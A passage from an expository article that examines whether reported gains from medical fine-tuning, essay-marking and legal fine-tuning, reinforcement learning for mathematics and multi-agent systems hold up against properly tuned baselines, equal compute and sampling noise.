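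Jeong and colleagues emphasise a larger effect, a rise in the zero-shot win rate from 9.4% to 70.5%. But between those two figures they also drop the significance test and count any lead as a win. With the test kept, the win rate for the six models in the table rises from 6% to 37%.

The researchers had chosen the shared prompt for the medical models, so it was not neutral. They did not test both models with the prompt that worked best for the base model. But developers of a medical model are likely to write their prompts while working with that model, so the comparison the researchers ran is the more realistic of the two.

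### What the losses and ties mean

Many of the 34 losses were probably failures to answer in the right format. When the software allowed only option letters, the total fell to 13, with BioMedGPT-LM-7B's losses falling from 12 to three and Meditron-7B's from ten to none. Their additional training seems to have damaged their ability to follow the format more than their knowledge of medicine. That is a defect for a user who reads free text, but it isn't evidence that general models have more medical knowledge.

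Two models can tie and still differ in ability, because the MMLU subjects have only 100 to 310 test questions each. If two models disagree on a fifth of the 135 anatomy questions, one must lead by about 7.5 points for the difference to be significant.

The search for prompts was weakest on these same subjects, which have only 11 to 33 validation questions. That is far too few to tell 110 candidate prompts apart, so the choice was partly luck. BioMistral-7B was the only medical model with more wins than losses in both free-text settings. With three examples in the prompt, it won six comparisons when its base model had a separately chosen prompt, and none when the base model used BioMistral's prompt. BioMistral's answers were the same in both cases, so the base model must have done better with BioMistral's prompt than with the one the search had chosen for it.

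In this study, the medical models had no consistent advantage over their base models on exam questions answered without reasoning, and the choice of prompt could make them appear to have one. This result is narrower than the study's headline numbers imply. Medprompt's results suggest that reasoning can add several points on MedQA, and Jeong and colleagues did not test whether it adds the same amount to both models in a pair.

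### Clinical notes and further fine-tuning

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, the same group (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to ten medical models and added eight tasks that use clinical notes, such as deciding from records whether a patient has diabetes. With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 27% of these comparisons, tied 17% and lost 57%.

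Two models did much better with zero-shot prompts. Clinical-Camel-70B won on seven of the eight tasks and Med42-v1-70B on six, with no losses. Their base model, Llama-2-70B, had no training in following instructions, whereas their own training data included conversations as well as medical text. Jeong and colleagues suggest this difference as a possible cause. When prompts included three solved examples, Clinical-Camel won none of the three tasks tested and lost two, which fits this explanation. Solved examples show a model what to do without an instruction, so they would help the base model catch up.

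The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each task. The medical models then scored higher on exam-style questions, by 1.6 points on average, but not on clinical notes. Medical pretraining may therefore be a slightly better starting point for further training, even if it helps little with prompting alone.

The nine earlier papers that introduced the study's medical models could not have detected most of this. Three did not compare the new model with its base, none tested whether an improvement was statistically significant, and only two accounted even partly for the choice of prompt.

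Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that someone working "truly" zero-shot may have no labelled questions for choosing a prompt. Their zero-shot baseline is tuned in Perez and colleagues' sense, but it is fair because both models had the same prompt search.

### Essay marking under new criteria

In a more recent case, fine-tuning still seems to help after allowing for the effect of the prompt, but by less than the reported gain. In *When Rubrics Change*, Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark school essays by criteria it had not seen in training. They used 500 argumentative essays by American students. Human markers had given each essay a level from 0 to 4 on each of six rubrics, such as how well the student deals with counterarguments.

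The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 350 essays marked under four of the rubrics, then tested it on 100 other essays under the remaining two. They did this three times so that every rubric was used for testing. Every prompt included a description of the rubric.

Ashok Kumar and colleagues mainly measure macro F1, which gives rare and common levels equal weight. The unmodified Llama scored 0.222 with a zero-shot prompt, and the fine-tuned version scored 0.353. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, since the backbone is the same. But the fine-tuned model also wrote a short justification before giving the level, while the zero-shot model gave only the level.

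In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers separated these effects by fine-tuning another version to give only a level, as the baseline does. Krippendorff's alpha, in the last column, measures agreement with the human markers after allowing for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Output | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
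| Zero-shot | level only | 0.372 | 0.222 | 0.251 |
| Fine-tuned | level only | 0.362 | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| Fine-tuned | justification, then level | 0.399 | 0.353 | 0.346 |

With matching outputs, the gap in F1 shrinks from 0.131 to 0.057. The fine-tuned model is slightly less accurate than the baseline but agrees better with the markers on the other two measures. Ashok Kumar and colleagues explain that the zero-shot model assigned most essays to a few common levels and missed the rare ones, and that fine-tuning taught it to use the whole scale.

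They conclude that zero-shot reasoning alone could not achieve these gains, but they report no result for the unmodified Llama with a justification or any other form of CoT, which they would need to support this conclusion. That result is hard to predict. The justifications added 0.074 to the fine-tuned model's F1, but the ones it was trained on were written by GPT-4.1, which had been given the correct level. The justifications may have helped mainly by improving the training data, and asking an unmodified 8-billion-parameter model to explain itself might achieve much less.

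A few-shot prompt is another missing baseline. If the zero-shot model's main problem was that it rarely used some levels, putting one marked essay for each level in the prompt might have partly corrected this with little effort.

Two larger models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, scored 0.410 and 0.450 with zero-shot prompts that asked for a level and a justification. The best fine-tuned Llama in the paper's headline comparison scored 0.431, but it had trained on human marks for the test essays under other rubrics. Without those marks, the best version scored 0.403. A school with new, unmarked essays would be in the second situation, where GPT-5-mini does about as well without fine-tuning.

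### Why one prompt can handicap only the base model

Giving a fine-tuned model and its base model the same prompt may not make the comparison fair. The fine-tuned model has learned the task's format and criteria from training examples, so it may depend on the prompt much less than the base model, which has only the prompt's instructions.

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) found this asymmetry in a legal study, *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, which used language models to check answers to questions about contracts. The model has to split each answer into statements, label each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and add any important points the answer left out, labelled as missing. The researchers tried three versions of the instructions on Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, before and after fine-tuning it on legal experts' labels.

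The number of labels of each kind shows how the instructions changed the model's behaviour.

| | Labelled correct, prompts 1 / 2 / 3 | Labelled missing, prompts 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 1,229 / 1,666 / 1,250 | 445 / 74 / 425 |
| Fine-tuned Haiku | 1,019 / 988 / 1,018 | 718 / 714 / 651 |
| Legal experts | 901 | 857 |

With the second prompt, the unmodified Haiku model almost stopped reporting missing points. The fine-tuned model reported about 700 missing points with each of the three prompts, much closer to the experts' total. Agreement with the experts' labels followed a similar pattern. The unmodified model had its lowest score, 0.469, with the first prompt, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.805 with the second and 0.796 with the third. Enguehard and colleagues write that the instructions had a significant effect on the unmodified model and only a marginal one after fine-tuning.

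The best prompt also changed, from the third before fine-tuning to the second afterwards. A team that chose its prompt by testing the fine-tuned model would have picked the second, then used it on the base model as well to treat the two equally, even though the base model did better with the third.

Suppose a base model scores 45, 50 and 58 with three prompts, and its fine-tuned version scores 80, 82 and 81 with the same ones. The gap is 35, 32 or 23 points, depending on the prompt. If a researcher picks a prompt at random, the base model scores an average of 7 points below its best, and the fine-tuned model only 1 point below. The average reported gap is then 30 points, compared with 24 if each model gets its best prompt.

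The asymmetry has limits. Jeong and colleagues' medical models had mostly trained on general medical text rather than on the test's task and format, and some remained sensitive to the prompt. Enguehard and colleagues list a separate fine-tuning experiment for each prompt, so each model had apparently trained with the same instructions it was tested with. A fine-tuned model can do much worse with unfamiliar instructions, as GPT-4.1 Nano did when Nowak and colleagues added CoT to its prompt.

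### A gap that survived three prompts

In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Granite-3.1-1b-A400M-Base, a small IBM model, to rate the reliability of a piece of web text from 0.1 to 1.0. They published results for several prompts with both the fine-tuned model, TrueGL-1B, and the base model, which makes their comparison easier to judge.

The first prompt contained only a request for a score. The second added criteria such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, and the third also included three scored examples. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the correct scores that a model's predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average score, and negative for anything worse than that average.

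| R² | Basic prompt | With criteria | With criteria and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, not fine-tuned | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| TrueGL-1B (fine-tuned Granite) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Gap | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 2 1B Instruct, not fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.58 | −2.46 |

The fine-tuned model leads its base by a wide margin with every prompt, so an unlucky choice of wording can't explain the gap. The prompt with examples hurt the fine-tuned model most, probably because it looked least like the training prompt. The base model's performance hardly changed. If Chandra and colleagues had tested only that prompt, they would have understated their system's advantage.

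Granite, however, was a very weak baseline. It is a base model with no training in following instructions, and it did no better than a constant guess. OLMo, an instruction-trained model of similar size, reached 0.58 with the second prompt. Chandra and colleagues write that TrueGL-1B beat OLMo by 0.33 with that prompt, but in their table the lead is 0.20 with that prompt and 0.33 with the basic one. OLMo's score fell sharply with the third prompt, so the choice among three reasonable prompts determined whether it was a fairly good baseline or a useless one.

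All three prompts asked for a number straight away, so the paper has no CoT baseline either. Reasoning might not have helped much, because of how the researchers produced the correct scores. They started with a rating for the website that published each text, used a program to corrupt many of the texts, and multiplied the rating by a fixed factor for each kind of damage. For an article from a site rated 0.9, replacing words with their opposites (a factor of 0.4) gave a correct score of 0.36, and repeating some words (a factor of 0.95) gave about 0.86.

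TrueGL-1B could learn these factors from more than 100,000 training examples. The other models had no access to them, however well they judged reliability. Listing the kinds of damage and their factors in the prompt would give the base model some of the same information and show how much of the gap comes from learning this scoring rule.

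## Reinforcement learning for mathematics and its understated starting scores

Many papers on mathematical reasoning make the same comparison as the fine-tuning studies. The researchers test a model, train it by reinforcement learning and test it again. The first score is the untuned baseline, and the increase is the apparent gap between the untuned and trained models.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. One round works as follows.

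1. The model writes several solutions to a training problem.
2. The program extracts the final answer from each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. A training algorithm, usually one called GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average. It makes the text of above-average solutions more likely and that of the others less likely.

If two of eight solutions are correct, for example, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct solution then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6.

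The model gets no reward for a correct answer that the grading program cannot read, so it learns the expected format along with any mathematics. As with fine-tuning, an unsuitable prompt or scoring script can then lower the model's starting score more than its final score.

### Seven papers with low starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers of this kind in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. Most of the papers tested Qwen models, and some reported large gains from training with little or no information about the right answers. Most of the seven reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases or in independent tests. In quite a few cases, the starting model, when tested properly, scored higher than the trained model.

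The seven papers include *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model with several kinds of reward, including random ones. The table also includes a later paper with the same problem, *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). All the scores are for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The standardised starting scores come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which gave each model a suitable prompt template and tuned its sampling settings.

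| Model and training | Reported start | Standardised start | After training | Reported gain | Gain over standardised start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards (Shao) | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards (Shao) | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards for format only (Shao) | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one example (Wang) | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
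| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one example (Wang) | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 | 28.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct rewards (Wu) | 40.8 | 64.6 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random rewards (Wu) | 40.8 | 64.6 | 57.5 | 16.7 | −7.1 |

The correction reduces every gain by 13 to 24 points. Two trained models score below the standardised starting score. The format-only model falls short by 1.1 points, which is less than the sampling error of about two points on 500 questions, but the 7.1-point shortfall in the last row is harder to attribute to chance.

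The last column also has a weakness, because it compares a trained model under one protocol with an untrained model under another. Better settings might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not re-run the models, so they could not check this. They asked researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs, which would let others test trained and untrained models under the same protocol. Until someone does, the best guess is that the gain under a single good protocol lies between the values in the two columns.

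They also compared some zero-shot scores after training with Qwen's few-shot scores before training, and concede that this is not fully fair. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which are easy to add.

### What lowered the starting scores

The prompt seems to be the main cause of the understated starting score in *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts and reported the results in an appendix.

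| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Responses with a readable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default: "reason step by step" and box the answer, in the system message | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| The default instruction, placed after the question | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| The prompt of Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Latin placeholder text before the question | 68.8 | 84.1 |

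Moving the same instruction from the system message to the end of the question added 13.8 points, as much as 300 steps of training with format rewards. The Latin placeholder text did even better, coming within two points of the model trained on random rewards.

The starting score of 49.4% was untuned in one ordinary sense, because Shao and colleagues used the developer's default system prompt. It was also the lowest of the five scores. The number of readable answers explains only part of the differences in score, since the "Math Problem" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default and still scored higher.

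Wang and colleagues found that only 60% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses before training contained a boxed answer. When a second language model looked for the correct answer anywhere in the response, accuracy was 35.8%, almost the same as the scoring script's 36.0%. With this prompt, the model often never reached the right answer, so a more lenient script would not have helped, although it would have fixed several of the low scores in earlier sections.

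They also tried the obvious cheap alternative, which was to put their single training example in the prompt instead of training on it.

| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 36.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen's four standard examples in the prompt | 49.8 | 59.2 |
| The chosen example in the prompt | 59.0 | 75.4 |
| After reinforcement learning on the chosen example | 72.8 | 79.2 |

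On the larger model, the prompt alone produced 24.4 of the 28.2 points. On the smaller model, it produced 23.0 of 36.8, so training added much more there. One group measured these figures with the same test procedure, so they are better evidence than a comparison across papers.

To find the example, Wang and colleagues first trained a model on 1,209 problems and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on them varied. They also saved the model trained on the example at many points during training and reported the version with the best average on the six test sets. This is selection on test data, and only the trained model benefited from it.

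Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique, lists suspected causes of understated starting scores in other papers among the seven. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* required an answer format on GSM8K that the untrained model rarely followed. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* used a zero-shot prompt with an unsuitable format, and the trained model did not beat the starting model's official few-shot score. The paper on VeriFree, a method that trains without an answer checker, set the temperature to 0, which Qwen's documentation advises against for the model it used. These are informed guesses, since the papers did not always describe their settings fully.

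### How much of the gain is format?

In the random-reward experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times, changing only the rule for giving rewards. One rule rewarded any response with a boxed answer, right or wrong. Another rewarded responses at random. If a model gained 20 points from the format rule and 25 from rewards for correct answers, it would not necessarily follow that 20 of the 25 points came from format.

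The first published figures suggested about that much. They appeared in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 newsletter article by one of the paper's co-authors. The paper itself gave different figures two weeks later.

| Gain on MATH-500 (points) | May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rewarded | 24.6 | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer rewarded | 23.2 | 27.1 |
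| Only wrong answers rewarded | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| Any boxed answer rewarded | 19.8 | 13.8 |
| Random rewards | 15.8 | 21.4 |

Format accounts for 80% of the gain from correct rewards in the May paper but 47% in the June paper, where random rewards overtake format rewards. Training length probably explains the reversal. In the June paper, the format-trained model scored 71.4% after 150 steps but 63.2% after 300, while the model trained on random rewards rose from 65.0% to 70.8%.

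Even if the numbers were stable, the gains could not be added together as shares of one total. Each comes from a separate training run, and the May gains for format and random rewards together exceed the gain from rewarding correct answers. Much of the format reward's gain also came from a change of strategy. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions and predicted the code's output, since it couldn't run it. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it used only words. After 150 steps of format training, it wrote code in 93% of its solutions. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping.

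Random rewards seem to work in a similar way. They should cancel out on average, because GRPO rewards and penalises any given behaviour equally often. But GRPO also clips each update, which limits how far it can change the probability of a token. Shao and colleagues calculated that clipping pushes the model, on balance, towards what it already tends to write. When they removed clipping, random rewards brought no improvement on average, though individual runs varied widely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO favoured the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, behaved as expected.

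This push helps a model only if the methods it already tends to use work well. Qwen2.5-Math does better with code. One version of OLMo 2 used code in 98% of its solutions, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its solutions in words. Random rewards nearly always failed to improve the OLMo and Llama models.

Familiar test questions may also contribute. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives contamination as the cause, meaning that test questions were in the model's training data. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 21.2% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Shao and colleagues' AIME results fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, which postdate the models' training data, rewards other than correct answers changed the score by −0.4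 to +4.5 points.

### The reply

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a second post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, answered the criticism of their baseline. The team accepted that papers report different starting scores because the model is so sensitive to prompts, and gave the Latin placeholder as a striking example. They said their results held across several prompts, and released their code and trained models.

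The reply defends the paper's main finding fairly well. Shao and colleagues had argued that Qwen models can improve on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to the reward, so a new method should also work on other models. They had never recommended random rewards as a training method. A low starting score makes the effect look larger, but it supports the same warning. By the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues had moved closer to their critics, writing that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". A summary accompanying the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a routine control. A method would then have to beat a model trained for the same number of steps with random rewards, which is much harder than beating the untrained model.

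### One question is worth 3.3 points

Prompts are only one source of error in these comparisons. AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth about 3.3 percentage points. AMC 2023, another common test, has 40 questions, worth 2.5 points each. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores on such tests vary when the model stays the same.

- The random seed, which determines the chance choices made during sampling, moved scores by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023 across 20 runs.
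- Temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable results.
- A related setting, top-p, which excludes the least likely next words, moved them by up to 8 points.
- The same model on five computer clusters varied by up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over seeds.
- Two testing libraries gave one model the same score and another 22.2% and 17.7%, with three seeds each.
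- Removing the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, lowered the scores of instruction-trained models. Base models sometimes did better without it.
- Low limits on output length lowered scores.

R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions generated by its R1 model, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard deviation of √2 × 4.8, or 6.8 points, which is about two questions. A paper that compares one run before training with one run after it could easily report a gain of that size even if training had no effect. With ten runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 2.1 points, which is why Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten.

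More runs cannot make 30 questions representative of mathematics, however. They only measure more precisely how a model does on those 30.

### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested models from many papers with the same software and hardware, choosing sampling settings separately for each model. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning for some of these models.

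| Method | Starting model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 84.9 → 85.1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 84.9 → 86.6 | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 84.9 → 87.8 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Light-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | 94.1 → 93.5 | 52.3 → 53.0 | 39.0 → 41.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 → 76.5 | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
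| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 → 79.4 | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 → 77.9 | 3.3 → 14.0 | 0.0 → 4.3 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 → 83.9 | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for Open-RS, STILL-3 or Light-R1. Among methods applied to distilled models, they found robust gains only for DeepScaleR. Their verdict on STILL-3 seems a little strict. The model's lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors if seeds are the only source of noise, although the lead shrinks to 1.7 points on AIME 2025.

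Reinforcement learning did much more for the Qwen base models. Gains of 12 to 19 points on MATH-500 remained when the base and trained models were tested with the same care, so the paper's blunter statements, such as one that RL methods "do not yield meaningful performance gains", don't fit its results for these models. Some of the gain may still come from format or strategy, since the Latin prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above 64.3% without any training.

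LIMR and Oat-Zero improved by 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but hardly at all on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to older tests.

They also compared the trained models with a stronger baseline, Qwen's own instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 82.9% on MATH-500, above both LIMR and Oat-Zero. Open Reasoner Zero beat the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all of the six tests except Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems.

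Re-testing can raise a result as well as lower it. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) re-ran a trained Nvidia model 32 times per test. Its score was 8.7 points lower than reported for Minerva but 6.4 points higher for AMC 2023.

### When the surprising results hold

Wu and colleagues wanted to know when training with random rewards or a single example works. In their paper, which Wu and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, they argue that it works when the model is already good at the task. They measure this by pass@k, the chance of success within k attempts. If a model writes n solutions to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

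pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model with 2 correct solutions out of 16 has a pass@1 of only 12.5%, but a pass@8 of 77%.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on mathematics and logic. SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles that were very hard for both models. Both had a high pass@k on Operation, one category of a reasoning test designed to need little prior knowledge.

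| Accuracy (%) | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| Format rewards | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 68.8 | 0.8 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| One selected example | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 | 69.2 | 0.8 |

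Correct rewards helped in every column. The other methods helped mainly on Operation and, for Qwen, on MATH-500, as Wu and colleagues predicted. Qwen's gain from random rewards on SynLogic was an exception. They found no sign that the models had memorised the Operation problems, so contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards.

Their explanation is harder to separate from the problem of low starting scores. A model that can solve a problem but often responds badly to the prompt will have a low score on one attempt and a high pass@k, which is the pattern they take as a sign of hidden ability. On MATH-500, their starting score for Qwen was 24 points below the standardised one, so better settings would have produced at least part of the gain from training.

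The SynLogic columns are the paper's best evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make up for an understated baseline. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen's score by 41 points and Llama's by 20, while rewarding the format left both at their starting scores.

### Matching the number of attempts

A trained model may also have an advantage because it is sampled more times. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring practice of reporting pass@k for the trained model while giving the base model fewer attempts. They recommend using the same k for both and plotting accuracy as k increases.

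Some gains that survived the earlier checks become much smaller when both models get several attempts at each problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR scored 9.0 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 with one attempt, 0.6 higher with five and 0.2 higher with ten. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models can solve nearly all the problems in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with about a thousand attempts per problem.

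DeepScaleR's nine-point gain is a real improvement for someone who asks a question once and uses the answer. Someone who can check answers automatically, for example by running software tests, could get almost the same result by sampling ten solutions from the untrained model, using roughly ten times the compute per question.

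## Multi-agent systems against one model with a single prompt

Extra attempts explained part of the gain from reinforcement learning. They matter even more when the specialised system involves no training and consists of many calls to the same model.

In a multi-agent system, a program calls the underlying model several times, gives each call a different role and passes text between the calls. Suppose the task is to find the founding year of the university a novelist attended. A planner splits the task into steps, one agent identifies the university, another uses its name to find the year, and an aggregator combines their outputs into an answer. All four agents may be the same model with different instructions.

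A single chain-of-thought call usually uses less compute than a multi-agent system, because the model writes one chain of reasoning instead of several. It also takes less design effort. Someone chose the system's roles, wrote a prompt for each and probably revised them after seeing failures, while the baseline uses one stock sentence. If the system scores higher, either difference could be the reason.

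Many comparisons between multi-agent systems and a single model vary both collaboration and the amount of computation. In *One Model, Many Minds*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four multi-agent systems built on Llama 3.1 8B. The plain model averaged 65.9% on five benchmarks, and AgentVerse, the best of the four systems, averaged 69.3%. The multi-agent systems used about 20 times as many tokens as the single-turn method that Zeng and colleagues propose. None of the single-model baselines took a vote over several samples, so the 3.4-point gain could come from collaboration or from more computation. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, two of the four systems scored slightly below the plain model.

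### Spending the same budget on votes

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, argued that a reasoning method is effective only if it beats a baseline with an equivalent budget. They measured budgets by the number of calls, the total number of tokens and the price:

cost = α₁ × input tokens + α₂ × output tokens

where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices per token. They prefer total tokens as the general measure.

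Their baseline was CoT with self-consistency. They allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question and compared three ways of spending them:

- Self-consistency drew 20 independent answers.
- Multi-agent debate used six agents for three rounds, or 18 calls.
- Reflexion, in which the model criticises its answer and tries again, made ten attempts with nine reflections between them, or 19 calls.

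Self-consistency regularly beat the other two on four of the five datasets and did about as well on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents.

In the first round of debate, six agents answer independently, which is the same as drawing six samples for a vote. From the second round on, each agent reads what the others wrote. This uses more tokens per call and makes the answers less varied, so a shared mistake is harder to correct. Wang and colleagues found that the variety of GPT-3.5's answers fell with every round.

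Independent votes help when the model is right more often than not. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority of five answers is correct 68% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 32%. On a benchmark with many questions that the model usually gets right, any system that samples repeatedly and takes a vote will score higher than a single answer, even if discussion between its agents adds nothing.

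The simple baseline did not always win when budgets were equal. Tree of Thoughts makes the model propose several partial solutions, rate them and continue from the best. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 did far better with this method than with any simpler one, and the simpler methods stopped improving early as their budgets grew. With GPT-3.5, however, Tree of Thoughts did worse than self-consistency.

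Reflexion also beat self-consistency by a wide margin when it had an oracle to identify the correct answers, but it lost when GPT-4 had to judge the answers itself. The oracle gave Reflexion access to the test's answer key, a much larger advantage than a few extra calls.

The study used only 100 questions per dataset, so the standard error of a score can be as high as five points. Its results are therefore better evidence that voting is a strong baseline than of any small difference between methods.

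### One long call or several short ones

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, equalized compute by letting the baseline reason in one call for as long as a whole team of agents, rather than by giving it more calls.

They used FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several linked facts. The models had no search tools. The baseline's prompt told the model to think step by step, then answer, and to be as succinct as possible. This single call received the entire budget of thinking tokens. Five multi-agent designs divided the same budget among their agents:

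- Sequential: a planner lists steps, one agent carries out each step and passes its result on, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- Subtask-parallel: a planner lists independent subtasks, and agents solve them at the same time.
- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
- Debate: two agents answer and then criticise each other, and a judge picks the better answer.
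- Ensemble: several agents answer independently at a higher temperature, and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives averages over both datasets and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

| Average accuracy (%) | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
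| Subtask-parallel | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

With 1,000 tokens, the single call leads every team by at least three points. With 10,000, three of the teams come within 0.6 points of it, so the title's "outperform" describes the 1,000-token results better than the 10,000-token results.

The sequential design is the most like a single call, because both work through the question in order. It still scores about four points lower with the larger token budgets. On MuSiQue's 1,175 questions, with 1,000 tokens, a single call to Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team missed, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single call missed. The difference of 52 is nearly four times its standard error. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places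 and other entities, and often drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

Tran and Kiela also reworded the questions to check whether memorised phrasing affected the result. The single call still outperformed the sequential team for both models they tested.

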